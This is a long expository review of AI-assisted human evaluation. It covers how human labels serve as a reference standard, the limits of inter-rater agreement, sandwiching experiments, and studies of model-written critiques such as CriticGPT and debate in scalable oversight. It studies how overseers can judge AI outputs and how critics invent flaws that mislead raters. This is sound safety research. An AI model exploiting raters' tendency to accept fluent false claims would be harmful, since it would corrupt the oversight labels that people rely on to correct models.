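# AI-assisted human evaluation as a reference standard for judging model outputs

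## Human labels, automated judges and how label accuracy is tested

In AI-assisted human evaluation, a person grades an AI model's output with help from an AI system and makes the final decision. The help may be a critique (a model-written list of claimed flaws in the output), the transcript of a debate in which two advocates argue for opposing answers, or evidence that a model has retrieved from the web or a document. Developers use human grades, or labels, to train models and to check the automated graders that replace people where human grading would cost too much. That check makes sense only if the human labels are correct, and often they are not. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that raters disagree with one another, overlook subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. Experiments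 can test whether AI help makes human labels more accurate, but they are hard to design because human labels are the usual standard for measuring accuracy.

A rater is a person who labels or scores a model's output. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares models' outputs. A raw preference label is a rater's choice, made without help, of the better of two outputs. An assisted label is one that a rater gives after seeing AI-produced help. The reference standard is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they score a judge. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the labels under test. A reference standard can contain errors, and the people who use it may not know how many.

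### One sentence, from model to score

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In one example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the model explains that algae bloom where phosphorus and nitrogen are abundant. The sentence being tested from its answer is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three raters with special training in fact-checking each mark such a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers use the majority's answer as the "golden" label, which in this case is "accurate".

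The judge is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for each claim, pick out quotations, reason from them and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the runs with faulty formatting and kept the most common verdict. The judge is counted as correct on the algae sentence if its verdict is also "accurate". It was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences.

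If the sentence had contained a small false claim that two of the three raters overlooked, a judge would have been scored as correct only if it overlooked the claim too. The 87.7% is therefore the judge's rate of agreement with the majority of three people. How much it differs from the judge's accuracy depends on how often the majority is wrong and whether the judge is wrong on the same sentences.

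With raw preference labels, the rater would see two answers about green lakes and pick the better one, and the judge would be scored as correct if it picked the same one. The correct choice is harder to establish in that case. Researchers can at least say which answer is more accurate if only one contains a false statement, but when the answers differ mainly in tone, there may be no correct choice beyond what people prefer.

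### Why agreement between raters does not prove accuracy

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators decided whether model responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of comparisons, and annotators who labelled the same responses agreed with each other on 88.9%. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, calls its annotators' majority votes "gold labels" and reports the judge's 92.67% agreement with them as "accuracy". Those annotators had a reference answer, so their task was closer to matching than to judging. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) treats high agreement among three undergraduate annotators as a sign of the labels' "overall quality and consistency", though agreement is clearer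 evidence of consistency than of quality.

Many such studies add Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The 88.9% agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* corresponds to a kappa of 0.76, which implies that the raters would have agreed on roughly 54% of the items by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still counts items on which both raters make the same mistake as agreement.

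Raters who make the same mistakes can agree more often yet produce less accurate majority labels. Suppose three raters each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), and the majority vote of the three is right on 89.6%. If all three err on exactly the same items, they agree on every item, but their majority vote is right on only 80%. Errors that fall on the same items more often than they would by chance are called correlated errors, and a majority vote cannot remove them.

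*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had two annotators score whether pairs of entries referred to the same thing, using pairs for which the right answers were already known. On the pairs that did not match, the annotators' agreement was almost perfect by the usual convention (κ = 0.891), yet they scored only 82.7% of those pairs correctly. They made no errors on the matching pairs, a pattern that would happen if both annotators leaned towards seeing a match. The samples were small, about fifty pairs of each kind, but agreement and accuracy were measured for the same people on the same items.

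The agreement rate between two raters does, however, limit how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree on a yes-or-no item, one of them is wrong, so if they agree on a share *a* of items, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *a*)/2. For an agreement of 88.9%, that maximum is about 94%. One of them is also right on every disputed item, so their average accuracy cannot fall below (1 − *a*)/2, but here that minimum is about 6%, which is too low to be useful.

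The same reasoning applies to the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) accepts agreement between automated judges and people as a kind of evidence, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, but argues that it cannot validate the judge if the human judgments are themselves invalid. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. The procedure compares the model with each annotator in turn, by how well each aligns with the remaining annotators. The paper warns that someone could deliberately pick weak annotators, and that in its simulations a model might then pass.

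### Where studies get the truth

To find out whether assisted labels are more accurate than unaided ones, researchers need answers that do not come from the raters being tested. Four sources are common, and each can be wrong for a different reason.

Planting errors is the cheapest way to test label accuracy. A writer takes a sound output and inserts a mistake, so that a summary gives the wrong year for a treaty or a program skips the last item of a list. The researcher then knows of one flaw in the output. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make, and a rater who gets better at finding planted errors may not get better at finding models' own. The output may also contain an earlier flaw that nobody recorded, and a rater who correctly reports it will appear to be wrong.

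Another approach is to limit raters' access to a source text. People who have read a whole story answer questions about it, and their answers are treated as correct. The raters under test see only the question or get too little time to read the story. This creates a clear gap in knowledge on a task that ordinary people can do, but the gap is artificial. These raters could close it by reading the text, whereas a layperson checking a proof or a diagnosis lacks years of training. People who have read the whole story also make mistakes, especially on questions of interpretation.

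Researchers can test code by running it and checking whether it returns the expected values, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Passing shows only that the program works on the inputs tested, so an incorrect program can pass if the tests cover too few cases. A correct program can also fail if a test requires a detail that the task didn't specify. Most of what people ask language models for can't be checked with tests like these.

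The remaining option is careful expert labels, which are the source of most "golden" data but are also made by humans. Jain and colleagues used a pool of raters trained for the task, collected three labels per sentence and dropped every sentence that any of the three raters thought needed no checking. They then reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them "very accurate", but gave no error rate. These labels are very likely better than what an untrained rater produces in a couple of minutes. But if the same web page misleads both trained and untrained raters, scoring against the golden label will count their shared mistake as correct and mark an assisted rater who wasn't misled as wrong. Jain and colleagues expect the problem to grow because golden labels become harder to collect as models improve, and they suggest that for some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no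 good way to get them.

Exam questions with a published answer key are a form of expert labelling, because an expert wrote the key. They also contain clerical errors. When Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, they repeatedly found formatting errors, and the maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. Bowman and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to have people answer those questions.

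### What a study has to compare

A study of AI assistance should compare raters who have the AI's help with raters who don't, on the same kind of items and under the same instructions. It also needs to measure the accuracy of the AI alone, because a rater who copies every AI verdict is exactly as accurate as the AI and will seem to have improved if the AI is better than she is. In Jain and colleagues' first round of experiments, unaided raters labelled 75.1% of sentences correctly and the AI 87.7%, so copying would have produced a gain of 12.6 points even if nobody checked anything. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Only then does accuracy give a clear reason to keep the person in the process.

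A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (cited in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*).

Average accuracy can stay the same even when raters often under-rely and over-rely on the AI, so it also helps to split the items by whether the AI was right. Raters under-rely when they stay wrong despite correct help, and over-rely when following wrong help makes them do worse than unaided raters.

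Studies of AI assistance can easily overlook the effect of practice on raters. Jain and colleagues ran their experiments in waves, drawing on the same pool of online workers, and measured unaided accuracy again each time. It rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. If they had compared assisted raters from the third wave with unaided raters from the first, they would have credited the AI with more than seven points that the raters had gained without it. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because raters in the third wave's experiments also spent about twice as long on each sentence, averaging 13.0 ratings an hour against 25.2 in the first wave. Studies need to control for time as well as practice, because help that makes people slow down may improve their labels for that reason alone.

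A comparison of assisted and unaided raters also has to use the same number of raters per label. Jain and colleagues found that using majority votes of unaided raters instead of their individual ratings raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. When they later compared majority votes of assisted and unaided raters, they capped the number of ratings per sentence at the same level for both.

### Flaws found, label accuracy and confidence

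Studies of AI assistance define "better evaluation" differently. Some count the flaws that raters find, some count correct labels, and others record how confident raters are. Assistance can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

Critiques can help a rater find more flaws and still lead her to give a worse label. Suppose one answer to a medical question has a serious error and another has three trivial ones. With a critique of each answer, the rater finds all four flaws instead of the two she would have found alone, but she may then prefer the first answer because its list of flaws is shorter. A critique may also claim a flaw that the answer doesn't have, and if she believes it, she counts more flaws but understands the answer less well. The number of flaws found matters when the aim is to repair an output, but a judge is scored only by comparing its verdict with the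 label.

Raters' confidence is an even weaker sign of accuracy. In one study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4, checked them through online research, and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Confidence ratings are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that raters who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. A study can check this only if it has the correct answers.

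### Sandwiching

Testing assisted raters requires a task that they cannot do well alone but that other people can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a method for this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

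Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had absorbed far more medical knowledge than the average person on a web forum, yet it often answered questions about symptoms as such a person would. Sandwiching tests whether people with no medical training can get sound advice from the model, and know that it is sound, without consulting a clinician. Clinicians only grade the result at the end. Cotra agreed with a commenter who insisted that experts take no part in the training process, including by supplying data. If expert answers are used earlier, success is little evidence that the method would work in the case that motivates the design, where no expert exists to ask.

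The design applies directly to labels. Unaided non-experts set the low accuracy figure and experts set the high one, and the assistance is judged by how much of that gap assisted non-experts close. The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adopts the same roles for users who lack the software expertise to specify what they want or to check what they get.

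Sandwiching does not work for tasks on which the model surpasses every expert, because no expert can grade the results. Cotra guessed that methods that had worked across several domains, and for people at several skill levels, would have a good chance of still working slightly beyond the level of the best humans. That seems reasonable for a small step, but it is an extrapolation that sandwiching cannot test.

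### An early test: Bowman and colleagues, 2022

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, ran the first well-known experiment in this form, with some simplifications. They used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could not retrain the model. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, modest by later standards. It helped participants only through unstructured conversation, without critiques or debate.

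Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. The MMLU questions called for specialised knowledge from school, university and professional exams. The questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, were about stories of roughly 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested this shortcut of giving people too little time for a task they could otherwise do. On QuALITY, the model had the story in its context. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after each question. They did the assisted questions first so that anything they learned would favour the unaided condition.

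| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% (a hypothesis) | 93.5% (no time limit) |

"Best prompting" means that the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a scoring model picked the most promising attempt before the final answer. The weighted votes count confident participants more heavily. On both tasks, a single person with the model beat both the person alone and the model alone, scoring about ten points above the model's best result. This encouraging result is called complementarity. The assisted vote closed half of the gap between the unaided vote and the experts on MMLU (12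 of 24 points) and about five-sixths of it on QuALITY. The MMLU fraction deserves little weight, because the 90% expert score is the test makers' estimate of how a committee of experts would do, not a measured result.

The participants' notes explain some of the gain. On MMLU, they learned to ask the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, to put each option to it as a true-or-false question, and to restart the conversation between questions so that one reply would not influence the next. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

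Several features of the experiment inflate the result or limit how far it generalizes. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task because these two, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY unaided, did far better than the other participants and better than the model. The sandwich design needs raters who are weaker than the model, but the exclusion also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The results come from four people and 100 questions in each condition. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which is impossible when the truth is unknown, though their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

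Access to the model also raised participants' confidence on MMLU more than was warranted. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 points to 12. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. On QuALITY, where people could check the model's claims against the text, calibration error fell from 17 points to 7.

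Recchia and colleagues later went back to the data and suggested that participants may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. On MMLU, assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model, both in the original data and in a replication. If the gain came from cross-examining the model, one would expect longer conversations to produce more correct answers. The pattern does not show that talking longer did harm, since people may talk longer about harder questions.

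A rough calculation gives the accuracy that rule could produce. Assume that a person either knows an answer or guesses among four options. An unaided accuracy of 57.2% then means knowing about 43% of the answers. If she accepts the model's answers to the other 57%, and the model is right on those as often as it is overall, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4% on MMLU, so they could have reached that score without catching any of the model's mistakes. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, against an observed 76.8%. The difference may reflect real checking, but 100 questions are too few to be sure of a gap that size. If the model did worse on the questions people could not answer, deferring to it would have produced a lower score, and the participants must have contributed more.

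This matters for assisted labels because the rule works only while people know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models improve. In their first study, they chose questions outside most participants' knowledge, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Across their two studies, the simple forms of help they tried brought no overall benefit.

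## Model-written critiques: the flaws they find and the flaws they invent

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment could have scored well by accepting the model's answer whenever they had none of their own. A critique instead makes separate claims about an output, and a rater can check each one against the source text or the code before she decides on a label. People who favour critiques expect confirming a flaw to be easier than finding it. For example, a rater who would miss a wrong date in a long report can confirm it quickly once she knows which line to read. But a critic (a model that writes critiques) can describe an invented flaw as fluently as a real one.

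### From comment to label

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe a user who asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer tests whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that the researchers trained as a critic, receives the question and the answer. It quotes the line with the test and comments that the test is insecure because someone could give another folder a similar name. The comment is right, and a rater can confirm it by trying a path in a folder called "/safedir-old", which would pass the test. CriticGPT also complains that the function opens files only for reading, although the user never asked to write to them. The researchers call trivial complaints nitpicks and acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other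 problems in this program.

The rater decides what to do with each comment. In that study, the reviewer opened a form that already contained the critique, and she could keep, delete or reword each comment and add her own. Reviewers often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters instead saw a list of suggested critiques and clicked a button to copy one into their own review. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. In both designs, the rater still has to work out how much the accepted comments should lower the answer's score.

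Invented flaws are hard to dismiss when they sound technical. In another of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a person had written a program to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT wrote that the program imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it ignored the tag that shows whether anyone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented but do not say which. A rater who doesn't know Python's encryption libraries could not tell from the wording.

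Some critic models have no option to report that an answer has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues made their model critique even perfect answers, for which it could only nitpick or invent flaws. In one of their published samples, a summary used "principals" instead of "principles", and all five critiques were about that word. Three gave the correct spelling, one said to add an "l" and one said to add an "a". The model also scored its own critiques for helpfulness, and in this sample it gave the two wrong ones the lowest scores. Such scores can help a rater decide which critiques to read first.

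### Flaws found in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained their models to imitate human-written critiques. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For the main experiment they chose passages long enough (roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, or word fragments) that reading everything would take some effort. They told raters to read only as much as they needed and to list as many flaws as they could. Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's helpfulness score. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Six raters worked on each question, one for each type of summary with or without assistance.

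Assisted raters recorded about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They noted at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unaided raters, and gave those summaries a mean rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. The largest increase was in minor flaws, especially complaints about omissions, but they also recorded more major and critical ones. Most of the flaws they recorded came from the model's critiques. They copied about as many as unaided raters found in total, and wrote about half that many themselves. They would probably have found some of the copied flaws anyway.

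None of these figures shows that the additional flaws were real, because a rater who accepted invalid critiques would also have recorded more flaws and given lower ratings. Saunders and colleagues used the deliberately misleading summaries to address this problem. Each summary's writer had recorded the intended flaw, and then judged whether each rater had found it and whether the other critiques were valid. Assisted raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time and unaided raters 27%, each with a margin of about 5 points. The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid and 73% of the unaided raters', while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 without assistance to 0.96 with it.

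This is the study's best evidence that critiques led raters to real flaws. But the valid share stayed about the same while the total rose, so the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. These summaries were also flawed by design. An invalid critique may do little harm when the summary deserves a low rating anyway, but it can turn a correct label for a sound summary into a wrong one. The check on intended flaws could not measure how often that happened.

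The number of critiques also affects how many flaws raters find. In an earlier trial, raters recorded 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes in each condition. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summarisation is not a hard task for people, who need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The raters were therefore missing flaws they could have found with more patience. Helping them is easier than helping a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge a critique.

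A critic may also fail to mention a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to predict whether an answer contained a flaw, and these predictions separated good answers from bad ones better than the critiques did. The gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. McAleese and colleagues later found that critics can also catch bugs in code that a classifier misses. In the tenth of cases where their largest bug-detecting classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A rater shouldn't treat a lack of criticism as evidence that an answer is sound, particularly if the same model wrote both the answer and the critique, since it may have the same blind spots in each.

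### Bugs in code: CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved the experiment to a harder task. Their reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training, and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per item.

The study used two kinds of bugs. For planted bugs, contractors inserted a subtle mistake into ChatGPT's code and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They tested each bug on a critic and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. For naturally occurring bugs, the researchers took answers that an earlier rater had scored low and clearly explained the problem with. These were real model errors, but the sample excluded any that people had overlooked. They were also easier to find and less severe than the planted bugs, which resembled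 models' own mistakes less closely.

Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They could see a description of the known bug, so it was easy to check whether a critique had caught it. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.

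Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers who worked alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. By removing false claims, they produced critiques with fewer invented flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unaided reviewers. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to those written by people alone in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones at about the same rate.

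That contribution is useful, but it depends on how well people can recognise a false claim. Contractors agreed with one another less often about whether a critique contained a nitpick or was thorough than about whether it mentioned the known bug. McAleese and colleagues worry that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims. If a false claim fooled both the reviewer who kept it and the contractor who graded the review, the study would count it as a real flaw. The reported reduction in invented flaws is therefore most reliable for those that an experienced programmer can recognise as false.

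### Trading thoroughness against false claims

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to say something false. McAleese and colleagues compare this with the trade-off between recall (the share of real flaws that a critic finds) and precision (the share of its claims that are true). They built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets them choose how to balance the two without retraining the model.

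It relies on a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique. The search starts by making the critic open a quotation from the answer, so that it has to comment on some passage. It generates four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then has to open another quotation in each of those, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

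R + λH

where R is the reward model's score, H is the number of passages quoted and λ is a bonus for each passage. With a small λ, an additional comment has to earn its place by raising R. A larger λ favours a longer critique even if the reward model thinks slightly less of it. The four settings that the researchers tried produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and they used the version with four for most of their results.

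Raising λ made critiques more thorough but increased the number of false claims. Reviewers working with CriticGPT improved on this trade-off by deleting some false claims while keeping most of the thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues do not know which value of λ produces the best labels. Finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each value, which they considered too expensive. The best value would also depend on the raters, since a programmer who can test each claim in a minute can use a longer list than someone who can't check the claims.

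### Direct tests of label accuracy

The most informative experiment would test whether critiques make people's ratings faster and more accurate, judged against careful readers of the full text. Saunders and colleagues tried a test of this kind before settling on the task of listing flaws. Raters chose the better of two answers, with or without critiques, and the judgments of groups of five unaided people served as the ground truth. Model-written critiques made raters faster, but improved accuracy by so little that the difference could have been due to chance. A clear result would have taken much more labelling, and the researchers dropped the design.

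The five unaided people may have overlooked some of the same flaws, which would have hidden part of any gain. But critiques written by people did produce a statistically significant improvement in the same design, so the test could detect useful help. The more likely explanation is that the model's critiques in 2022 were not good enough. Saunders and colleagues also found that raters judged the model's critiques helpful less often than human ones.

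McAleese and colleagues ran a cleaner test with programming-contest problems. They generated solutions to each hard problem until they had one that passed the test suite and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct and could not run the code. Some also saw one critique of each solution, written by an early critic without the search procedure. The researchers called the results "broadly negative". There was a small improvement, but it was not statistically significant.

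McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was unequal, because finding convincing wrong solutions took a great deal of computation and the critic got only one attempt at each. The ban on running code must also have made it harder for people to confirm a critic's claims. These are good reasons to expect better results from a stronger critic in a better setting. But the two experiments that compared labels with an independent standard found no reliable improvement from model-written critiques. The large effects appeared when researchers counted flaws or graded reviews.

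### The answers that raters had called flawless

One of McAleese and colleagues' results seems to bear more directly on labels. They ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers about as much.

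The 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate replication without that selection, so the two figures don't show that critiques reveal four times as many mistakes. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, the 24% would amount to 6% of all answers, the same as the unaided second rater's rate, and if it had flagged half, the figure would be 12%. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share it flagged. The critic may also have flagged answers that a second unaided rater would have marked down more often than average.

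They do not report checking either figure against ground truth, so some of the 24% may be sound answers that reviewers marked down because of an invented flaw. Reviewers evidently did not accept every critique, since about three-quarters of the flagged answers did not receive a substantially lower rating. But the exercise covered only top-rated answers, so any new errors could only lower a rating. A better comparison would take the flagged answers, show the critique to a random half of the second raters, and have experts settle the cases in which the ratings changed.

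### When more flaws found means worse labels

A made-up example shows how many false objections a rater can accept before her labels get worse. Suppose she labels 1,000 answers as sound or flawed, and 200 of them are flawed. Without help, she catches half of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. She misses 100 flawed answers and wrongly flags 40 sound ones, so 86% of her labels are correct.

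Now she gets a critic that makes a valid objection to 160 of the flawed answers and a false objection to 240 of the 800 sound ones. She accepts 90% of the valid objections and adds no flags of her own, so she catches 144 of the flawed answers. Her accuracy then depends on how many of the false objections she accepts.

| | Unaided | Accepts 25% of false objections | Accepts 40% of false objections |
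|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught, of 200 | 100 | 144 | 144 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged, of 800 | 40 | 60 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 88.4% | 84.8% |

She catches 44 more flawed answers in both assisted cases, so her labels improve only if she wrongly flags fewer than 44 additional sound answers. The break-even point is therefore 84 wrong flags in total out of 240, or 35%.

In this example, a rater who copied all the critic's objections would be right on only 72% of the answers. But at an acceptance rate of 25%, the rater and the critic together are more accurate than either alone. Critiques can therefore help even when many of their claims are false, provided that people are good at rejecting the false ones.

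The break-even point also depends on how common flaws are. If the rates stay the same but half of the answers are flawed, the rater can accept up to 90% of the false objections before her labels get worse. If only 5% are flawed, the limit drops to about 21%, because there are few flaws to find and many sound answers to object to. Experiments in which every output has a known bug, like McAleese and colleagues' main comparisons, provide little evidence about this risk. If models make fewer mistakes over time, raters will need to be more sceptical of a critic whose error rates stay the same.

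The rater would do slightly worse overall if she also checked the answers to which the critic made no objection. In the original example there are 600 of these, and only 40 are flawed. At her unaided rates she would catch 20 of the 40 but wrongly flag 28 of the other 560. Checking them would help only if she were more careful than usual or noticed the kinds of flaws that the critic tends to miss.

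### How often critics invent flaws, and how often people accept them

The rate of false objections in the example, 30% of sound answers, is higher than in recent tests with newer models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and another agreed or disagreed with it. The problems came from programming contests, with tests that checked the code, and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. Critics objected to a correct solution on 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. All the judges were models, so the results do not show how people would have responded.

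Those percentages are shares of all items, including the ones with wrong solutions. The worked example requires the share of correct solutions that the critic objects to, which readers can calculate from the counts Elasky and colleagues publish. The last column of this table applies each critic's rates to the 1,000 answers above, with the same rater and the same 200 flawed answers.

| Critic and task | Objects to wrong solutions | Objects to correct solutions | False objections the rater can accept before labels get worse |
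|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 1.3% | All |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 2.8% | All |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 73% | 4.7% | All |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 47% | 4.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 63% | 16% | 40% |

With three of the five critics, the rater would do better than she does unaided even if she accepted every false objection. These critics' main weakness was missing errors. In every pairing of models, they endorsed a wrong solution more often than they objected to a correct one. They may have invented few flaws partly because they were free to agree, unlike the model that had to critique a perfect summary.

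The table probably makes the critics look better than they would in ordinary use. Each solution was either right or wrong, whereas a long answer to an open question contains many more things a critic could plausibly complain about. The table also counts any disagreement with a wrong solution as correct, whatever the critic's reason. In one transcript, the critic found the input on which a program failed but was wrong about what the program would print. A human rater who checked the predicted output might have rejected the whole objection.

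Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how easily someone can check an objection. A false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with one of the examples. With code, a critic can make a mistake while tracing the program line by line. In one case, the critic left out a step that reduced a counter at the end of each loop, and so concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposing model pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its faulty calculation. Running the program would reveal the error at once, but someone who only reads the critique may well believe it.

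How often people accept invented flaws is harder to establish. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes with a review written by GPT-4. On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues the model raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so the share of invented issues they kept could be different. But if it was anywhere near 89%, it would be far above the 35% limit in the worked example. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), seeing a model's suggested labels also moved annotators' own labels towards those suggestions.

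The review also changed where the developers looked. Those who worked alone commented on many different parts of the code, while those who started from a model's review mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. This supports the assumption in the worked example that an assisted rater adds few flags of her own. The assisted developers found more low-severity problems than the unaided developers but no more high-severity ones. A list of minor problems can take attention away from a serious problem elsewhere, and the total number of flaws found does not show this.

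Tufano and colleagues included a third condition to test what a perfect critic would achieve. They wrote reviews that named every planted problem, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that a machine had produced them. The developers still saved no time compared with working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A critic that never invents flaws would improve the labels, but it would not save raters time unless they had a reason to stop checking its comments.

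### Experiments with people since 2025

It is hard to find an experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people labelled outputs with and without critiques from a current frontier model and the researchers knew the right answers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines critiques in everyday use. It covers how developers respond to code-review comments written by AI agents, including how a developer's experience affects whether the comments get resolved. But a developer can resolve a comment by making a change the code did not need, so the resolution rate does not measure how accurate the comments are.

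*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) is the closest recent study. Its participants, most of them experienced annotators, answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams that were too hard for most of them. In one condition they saw two answers from a model, with the reasoning. In another they also saw two critiques, in which the model compared those answers and gave its own verdict. Scoring both conditions against the exams' answer key shows what the critiques added. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, which are well behind current systems.

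| Questions and model | Person alone | With two answers | With two answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Critiques added between 1.6 and 7.8 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 64 questions, so these gains would amount to two, one and five more correct answers. All three are in the same direction but too small to establish much. The critiques also contained verdicts, so a participant could have gained by counting how many times the model chose each option, without checking any of the reasoning.

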